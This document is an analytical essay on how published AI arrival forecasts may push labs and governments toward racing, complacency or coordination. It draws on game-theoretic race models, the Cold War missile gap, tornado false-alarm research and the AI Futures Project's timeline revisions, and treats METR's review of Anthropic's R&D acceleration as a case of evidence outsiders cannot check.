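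One weakness in the premise is that the size of a lead matters more than the date. Suppose forecasters expect one lab to reach a milestone in 2030 and its rival in 2031, and then move both dates forward by three years. The first lab is still a year ahead and can still spend six months testing without losing its lead. The constant-hazard example gives a different answer because it assumes the lab cannot tell how close its rival is and a nearer date means a faster rival. A near date therefore adds most to the disadvantage of delay when progress is secret, or when AI is improving so quickly that half a year's work is worth more than it used to be.

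A near date also limits what a lab can do to win. With five years to go, it can raise money, buy chips and build data centres. With one year to go, most of that would come too late, and its main option is to move the chips and staff it already has from safety work or customers to research. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, forecasts of distant AI would encourage rivals to invest, while forecasts of imminent AI would encourage them to cut safety work.

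### What a delay can prevent

A nearer date also makes care more valuable, since it leaves less time for safety research. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a lab, coming second to a rival whose AI works safely is worth 20, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. Releasing the system now carries a 30% risk of disaster, so it is worth 70. Six months of testing would cut the risk to 10%, but a rival that got there first would release a system with a 30% risk.

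If the rival's median arrival is five years away, waiting to test is worth 0.93 × 90 + 0.07 × 14, or about 85, and the lab should test. If the median is one year away, waiting is worth 0.71 × 90 + 0.29 × 14, or about 68, and the lab should release at once. But the early date may also mean that safety researchers have had less time to solve the main problems. If a rushed system now carries a 50% risk and testing still brings it down to 10%, releasing is worth 50 and waiting about 67. With the rival one year away, testing becomes the better choice when the risk of rushing passes about 32%.

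An early date encourages a lab to rush only if the lab thinks the danger is moderate. Forecasters who publish an early date with a warning, as the AI Futures Project does, give readers reasons both to hurry and to be careful. An official who accepts the date but doubts the danger has only a reason to hurry.

Economists have reached similar results with more elaborate models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can develop AI at any speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When either firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If profits would grow by 20% a year with both firms racing and 10% with both keeping to the pace of safety research, both would do better at the safer pace if racing brought a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year, the difference between the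 two growth rates.

Each firm may be tempted to cheat on a plan even when it is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm wants to leave on its own, is racing. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and at levels in between, the firms could settle into either racing or not racing. The lab leaders who called for slower development in September 2026 may have done so because they thought the risks were high.

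*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen when a player expects its rival to deploy anyway. Holding back would not avoid the disaster, so its size no longer affects the player's choice. The two models differ mainly in whether one player's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. A forecast of great danger will do little to slow a company that thinks its own caution would not prevent the disaster.

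### Race models and the curse of too much information

The best-known model of an AI race is older than any of these forecasts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

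A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team will choose one just under 0.3 and win, because a 30% chance of success is better than defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where its rival could win only by taking no precautions at all. The risk of disaster is then 80%. If the gap had been 1, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

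Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
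| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own strength, because they can't tell when cutting corners would win. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Sharing everything is sometimes safer than each team knowing only its own strength, as in the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less.

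Later researchers have qualified this result. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side some chance of winning. In their model, a number, m, measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to race, while those who learn that they are close cut their precautions drastically. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters.

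Hostility also matters in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable, the state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no dates. Teams choose their safety levels once, and nothing depends on whether AI is two or twenty years away. Forecasts could enter the model only by giving teams information about capability. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to the model's case of complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A credible timeline forecast gives them some information about that difficulty, so it might move them away from complete ignorance, which is the safest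 case in the model. A scenario that shows two rivals almost level could do more harm than a date alone, because the leader cuts safety when the gap is small.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first ten such missiles by mid-1959 at the latest. They thought it could have 100 about a year after the first ten and 500 within another year or two. Journalists and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential election.

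| Figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US estimate of December 1957, for 1960–62 | Up to 500 |
| US estimate of September 1961, for that autumn | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About four launchers |

The forecast was wrong by a factor of about a hundred, but it helped cause a build-up. Congress pressed President Eisenhower to spend more on missiles than he wanted to. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, or none in the Soviet Union's favour, but Kennedy expanded the missile programmes anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

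The forecast cannot explain all of this. The United States had given its own long-range missiles top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the armed forces wanted large numbers of them for other reasons. The build-up continued after McNamara's admission, perhaps because the forecast had created commitments that were hard to undo, or because it had never been the main reason. Eisenhower resisted the pressure partly because he had seen photographs from American spy planes, while members of Congress and voters had mostly seen the frightening public figures.

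The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American overestimate of Soviet missiles by boasting that his factories were producing them like sausages. AI companies have a similar reason to exaggerate, since an early date impresses investors and recruits. A rival government that takes such a date literally may speed up its own AI development in response to progress that has not happened.

### Do rivals reason alike?

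Fear of a German atomic bomb did more than the missile gap to start a weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite it as an example of a race that depended on a false belief about a rival. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, privately urged the government to delay until scientists had done more calculations on whether a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere. The government prioritised development, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

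American officials may be making a similar mistake about China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Douthat's *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that the two countries' AI goals are too different to call their competition a race. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing in other ways because they lack some resources and Beijing's policy has a different focus.

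This may be changing. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Chinese lab leaders now speak openly about AI that improves itself, and that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. He also notes that a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

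If he is right, American forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 and 2028 describe a race that Chinese companies have only partly joined. Such a forecast could help bring China fully into the race, since Chinese readers can see how seriously Americans take it and conclude that they have to respond.

A public forecast can speed up rivals who don't believe it. People who want to match each other's behaviour give a public forecast extra weight because they know everyone else has seen it. A company that privately doubts AGI will arrive in 2027 may still hurry if it thinks its competitors expect it then.

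### From fear to action

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how more than 300 people behaved in a simple race, playing in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or choose unsafe development, advance one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

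Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analyses, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

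The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they need confirming with new participants. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Every pair also faced the same uncertain end point, so the experiment did not test the effect of nearer dates. Telling some pairs that the race would end after three rounds and others after twenty would test that effect directly.

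A more practical objection is that chips and revenue set the pace of AI, so forecasts can change little. The title of a podcast episode by Sebastian Mallaby, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, sums up part of this view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates it with a model in which three labs go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months if each spends half its computing power on research. In the model, cutting that share to a quarter delays them by only about four months, because their total computing power doubles every six months anyway.

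Gan also finds that labs in his model race mainly to win customers and commercial leadership. At full speed, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. Impatience and a lab's tendency to ignore the harm it causes to the others would lead it to refuse a delay only if that reduction were below 0.0075. The rest of its reluctance to delay must come from the wish to beat competitors, which a lab can have whatever date anyone has published.

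Gan's results still leave room for forecasts to matter. He takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so his results depend partly on that group's assumptions. When he shortens the period to less than about 13 months and keeps the labs equally eager to win, they race even faster. A forecast could also affect the supply of chips by influencing the investors who pay for them.

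Chip supply also limits how fast labs can move much more than how careless they can be, because a lab with no spare computing power can still shorten its safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

The labs' recent behaviour gives mixed evidence of a race. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and one of its executives cited competitors. But that August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model despite the same competition. Neither company gave a public timeline forecast as its reason.

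### Forecasts as cover

Some critics think dates are mostly an excuse for what companies and governments already want to do. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that talk of superintelligence is "politics masked as predictions". In his view, the people building AI present its arrival as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep it safe, a role that conveniently requires huge investment and little regulation. He thinks this also draws attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

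Companies have used the race to argue against rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that regulating its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its AGI race with China. But O'Sullivan's own examples show that fear of superintelligence can also lead to regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government, and Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the earliest dates, wants an industry-wide pause, which suggests that it isn't only trying to help the labs.

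Forecasts can still matter if companies talk about a race only as a pretext. An early date can help a company argue against a law if legislators believe the date, even if the company does not. The forecast then speeds up AI by weakening the rules, even if the labs' own plans don't change.

Presenting AI as inevitable also leaves out the possibility of a slowdown, which suggests that if one company or country held back, another would just take the lead. Readers who accept this will expect their rivals to keep going, and a race depends on that expectation.

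### The case for racing and the case against it

Supporters of racing argue that AGI could be built soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They fear that an authoritarian government would use this power to end free elections and control its people permanently. If such a government is already racing, holding back could mean losing for good. Vance told The Blaze that if China caught up, the United States might never regain its edge.

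Other arguments for speed do not depend on defeating anyone. If AGI is safe, it could cure diseases and raise incomes, and each year of delay postpones those benefits. Some safety research may need more powerful AI, both to study and to help with the work. Aschenbrenner added that a country can slow down at the most dangerous stage only if it has a comfortable lead over its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show this reasoning. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other country does, each does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

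They object that this leaves out the risks to the winner. A country that rushes might lose control of its own AI, provoke a rival into a preventive war, or see a small group seize the technology. If these risks cut the payoff from racing alone to 2 and from racing together to 1, racing is better only if the other country races. If the other country holds back, holding back yields 3 and racing yields 2. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds the same pattern for companies, which at high risk would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. An early date might then make both sides race only because each expects the other to.

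Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible, partly because each country's behaviour affects the other's. American talk of winning could persuade China to race.

Their case is stronger if AGI is dangerous, and an early date makes AGI more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research. But an early date also makes the cooperation they want between rivals harder to achieve, because negotiators would need time to agree on inspections that both sides trusted. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

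## Do distant or missed dates breed complacency?

People who expect AI soon may race, but forecasts could also lead officials and companies to make the opposite mistake and put off preparing. A distant date can make waiting look sensible, and an early date that passes without the event can discredit the next warning. Readers may also dismiss a forecast because its author would gain from being believed. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, though mostly on the general public and mostly outside AI.

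### Waiting for a distant date

Putting off preparation is reasonable if AI is far away and a later start still leaves enough time. Suppose a government's forecasters put the median arrival 25 years from now. The government could start training inspectors and writing emergency plans today, or wait five years and save 10 units of money and effort. If it waits and AI arrives within those five years, it will lose 100 units because it is unprepared. With a constant hazard, as in the earlier example of the two labs, the chance of AI arriving in that time is 1 − 2^(−5/25), or 13%. Waiting therefore loses 13 units on average and saves 10, so the government should start now, even though the median is 25 years away.

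The answer depends on the chance of an early arrival, which a median doesn't show. If the forecasters expected steady progress and gave only 5% to the next five years, the expected loss from waiting would be 5, and the government would do better to wait and learn more about what it was preparing for. Some real forecasts have a short median and a very wide spread. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Lifland's median was January 2030. An official who remembered only that date would not know that he also gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, ten months after the update, and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.

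A government that waits also has to trust its forecasters, and in Todd's comparison superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest AI progress. The superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was a score of 32%, higher than most, but the best AI reached 94% in September.

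Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, but on a steady exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

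This record covers a short period, and the errors are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress would make most forecasts too slow at once. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now. The expert panel's median of 2050 is for AGI in non-physical work, a much broader milestone than a mathematics test. The panel's underestimates of benchmark progress are a good reason to move that median earlier, but they don't show by how much.

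None of this shows that distant dates make people relax. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested something close to that in March 2024, in an experiment with 2,440 American adults summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment but did not change views on policy.

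According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the study, worry about job loss rose significantly only in the 2060 group. If distant dates made people complacent, that group should have been the least worried of the three. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away. But a significant result in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differed, so this is weak evidence that distant dates worry people more. The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract.

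The experiment was about jobs, and people may respond differently to a risk of catastrophe. Its participants were members of the public who had read one short text, whereas the officials who decide when to spend money may have read dozens of forecasts. The public's reaction still matters to politicians deciding whether to prepare. If early dates don't make voters demand action, forecasters have to persuade the politicians directly.

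### Warnings that turn out to be false

Tornado warnings are useful for studying the effects of missed predictions because forecasters issue many of them, and about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. The proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms come to more harm.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence that false alarms make people complacent about tornado warnings. They studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other influences on casualties. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that proved false) was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The national ratio fell over those years, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4–11%.

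Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from false alarms is about equal to the benefit of longer notice. Forecasters who issue warnings more readily catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by issuing warnings either more or less readily. AI forecasters face a similar choice, since early dates give more notice if they are right but reduce trust if they are wrong.

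Later research has not consistently found this effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. The actual ratio did not predict whether they had taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves. People were more likely to act if they thought false alarms were common, and also if they thought alerts were accurate.

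Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. County false-alarm ratios are a rough measure, because a county may have had only a few warnings. For about 30% of the people surveyed, every local warning in the previous five years had been false, so the ratio could not distinguish between their counties. A 2015 survey that Lim and colleagues discuss found that the actual ratio predicted behaviour, although people did not perceive it correctly. If so, a poor record may make people less careful without their noticing.

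A missed AI forecast differs from a false tornado warning because the predicted event may still be coming. A family that shelters from a tornado that never forms has lost an hour and can stop worrying until the next warning. Lim and colleagues also count a warning as false if the tornado comes at a different time from the one predicted. By that definition, a forecast of AI in 2027 would be a false alarm if AI came in 2029, but a government that had stopped preparing in 2028 would be in serious trouble.

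How much a missed date should damage trust depends on what the forecaster claimed. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The forecaster gives AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives it 5%. If 2027 ends without it, the reader should lower her confidence in the forecaster from 50% to 39%. But if a newspaper had reported the forecast as "AI will arrive in 2027" and she had taken that to mean a 95% chance, her confidence should fall to 5%. The larger drop comes from the headline, since the forecast was the same in both cases. Australia's central bank lost trust in a similar way when the public forgot the conditions attached to its "2024" guidance on interest rates.

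### A date that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly, which shows how this works in practice. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used the year the group considered most likely, and over the next nine months the members' medians moved later. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that events were going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to AI getting better at long coding tasks faster than the group had expected.

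| When they gave it | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

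The figures before November are medians. The milestones also differ, so the table does not show a single date moving back and forth. An Automated Coder would come before an SAR because an SAR would have to replace researchers as well as programmers.

The November revision followed METR's report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the METR team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive of their models. Kokotajlo, who had expected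 the earliest dates, had previously put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%.

News outlets treated the January 2026 revision as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and that several articles had presented Lifland's settings in the group's new model as Kokotajlo's view. The group partly blamed itself, because its website had shown Lifland's settings by default and it had not reported its earlier medians prominently.

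The Irish Examiner mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected later dates, but it still reported that the group's date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The change that made headlines was small compared with the earlier drop in his median, from about 2070 in 2018 (by Lifland's rough reconstruction) to 2027 by the end of 2022.

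When the date moved closer in November 2026, the headline of Croxton's article again led with an admission of error, "I was seriously wrong". Someone who read only the headlines would have seen experts admit mistakes in opposite directions within a year. They might reasonably conclude that nobody can predict AI timelines, which could make them as complacent as a distant date would. The forecasters were right to revise their dates in response to new evidence, but readers can easily mistake this for incompetence.

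### Late or wrong?

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so its authors could check them. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On a benchmark of software tasks, the best real score by the middle of 2025 was 74.5%, well behind the scenario's 85%.

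The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. A government that concluded in early 2026 that the scenario had failed would therefore have perhaps a year and a half more, at most, than the scenario's dates implied.

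Readers have reason to be careful with these figures, because Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own predictions and the result depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories of prediction gives 58–66%, which they prefer, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which would have delayed the scenario's events further, so they did not assume a constant pace.

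Kokotajlo's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. He correctly described chatbots, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training runs. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which did not happen as he predicted. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China brings its AI labs under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

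A failed political forecast is a poor reason to doubt a technical one, because technical progress often follows a steady curve that forecasters can extend, and politics does not. People who ignore the technical forecasts because the political ones failed will be unprepared for the technology. Trusting the political forecasts because the technical ones succeeded may also mislead people, for example into believing that China is racing in ways it is not.

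### Why interested forecasts are hard to believe

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) set out the standard model. An expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, but wants her to act a little differently from how she would if she knew the truth. In this model, the expert can still pass on some information, but only in broad categories. The further apart their interests are, the fewer categories the expert can use.

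Suppose AI will arrive in the next 20 years, with every date equally likely. A company knows the date and the government does not. The government wants to plan for the true date, but the company wants it to plan for two years earlier, perhaps to get faster permits for data centres. If the government believed any figure it heard, a company that knew AI was 13 years away would claim 11. The government would expect this and add two years. The company would then claim nine, the government would add four, and so on until the government could learn nothing from the company's figures.

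The company can still give the government useful information by saying "soon" or "not soon". The government takes "soon" to mean up to 14 years and "not soon" to mean 14 to 20, and it plans for the middle of the range, which is seven or 17 years. If AI is exactly 14 years away, the company wants the government to plan for 12. Seven and 17 are both five years from 12, so the company has no preference between the two messages. If AI is coming sooner than 14 years, it prefers to say "soon", and if later, "not soon". The company is therefore honest when it chooses between these messages, although it would lie about an exact date.

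The categories are uneven, with "soon" covering 14 of the 20 years, because the government has to allow for the company wanting it to plan early. If the company wanted the government to plan five or more years too early, even two categories wouldn't work, and the government should ignore everything the company said. If it wanted the government to plan only one year too early, the company could use three categories.

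An AI company's public forecast has some credibility because outsiders can eventually check it and judge the company by its record. Vague wording makes forecasts harder to check. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for an AI plan. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's blog post about them said that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay had said only that such AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The document Anthropic submitted said it could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it would be built during the current administration.

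These statements sound alike, but a reader could take them to mean anything from a serious possibility to a probability well above 50%, and a company can later point to whichever version proved right. To test the prediction, Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. It would count the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the work that defines powerful AI, which in its view also includes the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. Company staff could fairly easily judge whether AI had automated AI research, while outsiders might have to wait for a public release. If Anthropic meant 50%, one miss would not prove much, but Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's leaders should admit the miss and change their views.

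Redwood Research also worked out what interim progress to expect if Anthropic was right. AI would be making Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast in June 2026 and about five times as fast in September. Redwood itself forecast a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times in an April survey, but Kokotajlo's estimate for coding in August was two times. Anthropic was on schedule by the staff's figures and well behind by Kokotajlo's, so the result of this check on the company's forecast depended on whether one believed its own employees.

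### Correcting for an interest

Readers can discount a forecast from someone with a stake in it without ignoring it. If a company leader has good private evidence, her honest estimate of a date might typically be off by one year. If she publishes a date one year earlier than that estimate, her published date is typically off by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 years. An outsider with no stake and less evidence might be off by three years. The leader's biased forecast is then more useful than the outsider's honest one, and a reader who knows the size of the bias can add the year back, which reduces the typical error to one year.

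Todd's results support this. Readers who pushed the company leaders' dates back somewhat would have done better than those who trusted the superforecasters, who had less to gain from an early date. Redwood Research, which was explicitly sceptical of Anthropic, expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic passed that level ten months early.

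Discounting a claim is most reasonable when it is vague, nobody can check it, and the speaker has a strong reason to want people to believe it. Ignoring it entirely is a mistake if the speaker also knows more than anyone else. Some AI researchers say they will soon automate their own work. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the companies thought this possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think so is some evidence for it. They give this evidence only modest weight because many other researchers expect later dates.

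Readers also have to judge whether a company is exaggerating its progress, because it may instead be understating it. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

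A company that likes investors to expect rapid progress later might still have reason to play down its current progress if a higher figure would bring new safety obligations. This is a guess about incentives, not evidence of what Anthropic intended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, an official who automatically discounted every company statement would have underestimated progress even more than Anthropic did.

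### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

An independent evaluator can make an interested party's claim more believable by checking it. That helps explain why METR's report changed so many minds, and why this annoyed Mowshowitz. He asked why people had needed three METR staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. He thinks most of them should have revised their timelines long before, and that some then went too far and started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

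METR had far more evidence than just company statements. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A composite of many benchmark scores showed Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But under other assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well.

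The doubling therefore rests partly on judgement and on evidence readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where the missing evidence mattered. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

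News reports simplified the finding. The Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said development was moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's comparison was with an average over 19 months and covered only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to grade. A lab could double its pace on these and still struggle to decide which experiments are worth running.

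The AI Futures Project's new date depends heavily on METR's central figure. Suppose Anthropic were improving its models at only 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of the range METR said would not surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be making progress about 1.2 times as fast, rather than 1.7. That would remove much of the case for moving the forecast so much earlier. Several of Lifland and colleagues' other methods also pointed to 2027, but they named the METR report as their most important reason.

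METR, an independent group, has now reviewed the evidence, but sceptics who distrust AI companies still have to trust its reading of material they cannot examine. Publishing the evidence would answer them, but it might also give rival labs the details they need to go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions for that reason in a post on X, while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check.

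## Can a shared forecast help rivals coordinate?

A forecast that makes one lab hurry could also help several labs slow down together. Labs and governments that compete over AI would all suffer from a disaster, and each might hold back if it expected the others to do the same. A private warning rarely creates that expectation, because its recipients can't tell who else received it. A public forecast reaches all the rivals at once, and each can see that the others have read it.

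### Knowing what a rival knows

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for a dangerous race, a country does better by holding back only if the other country holds back too. If the chance of that is p, holding back has an expected payoff of 3p and racing has one of 1 + p, so a country should hold back only if p is above 50%.

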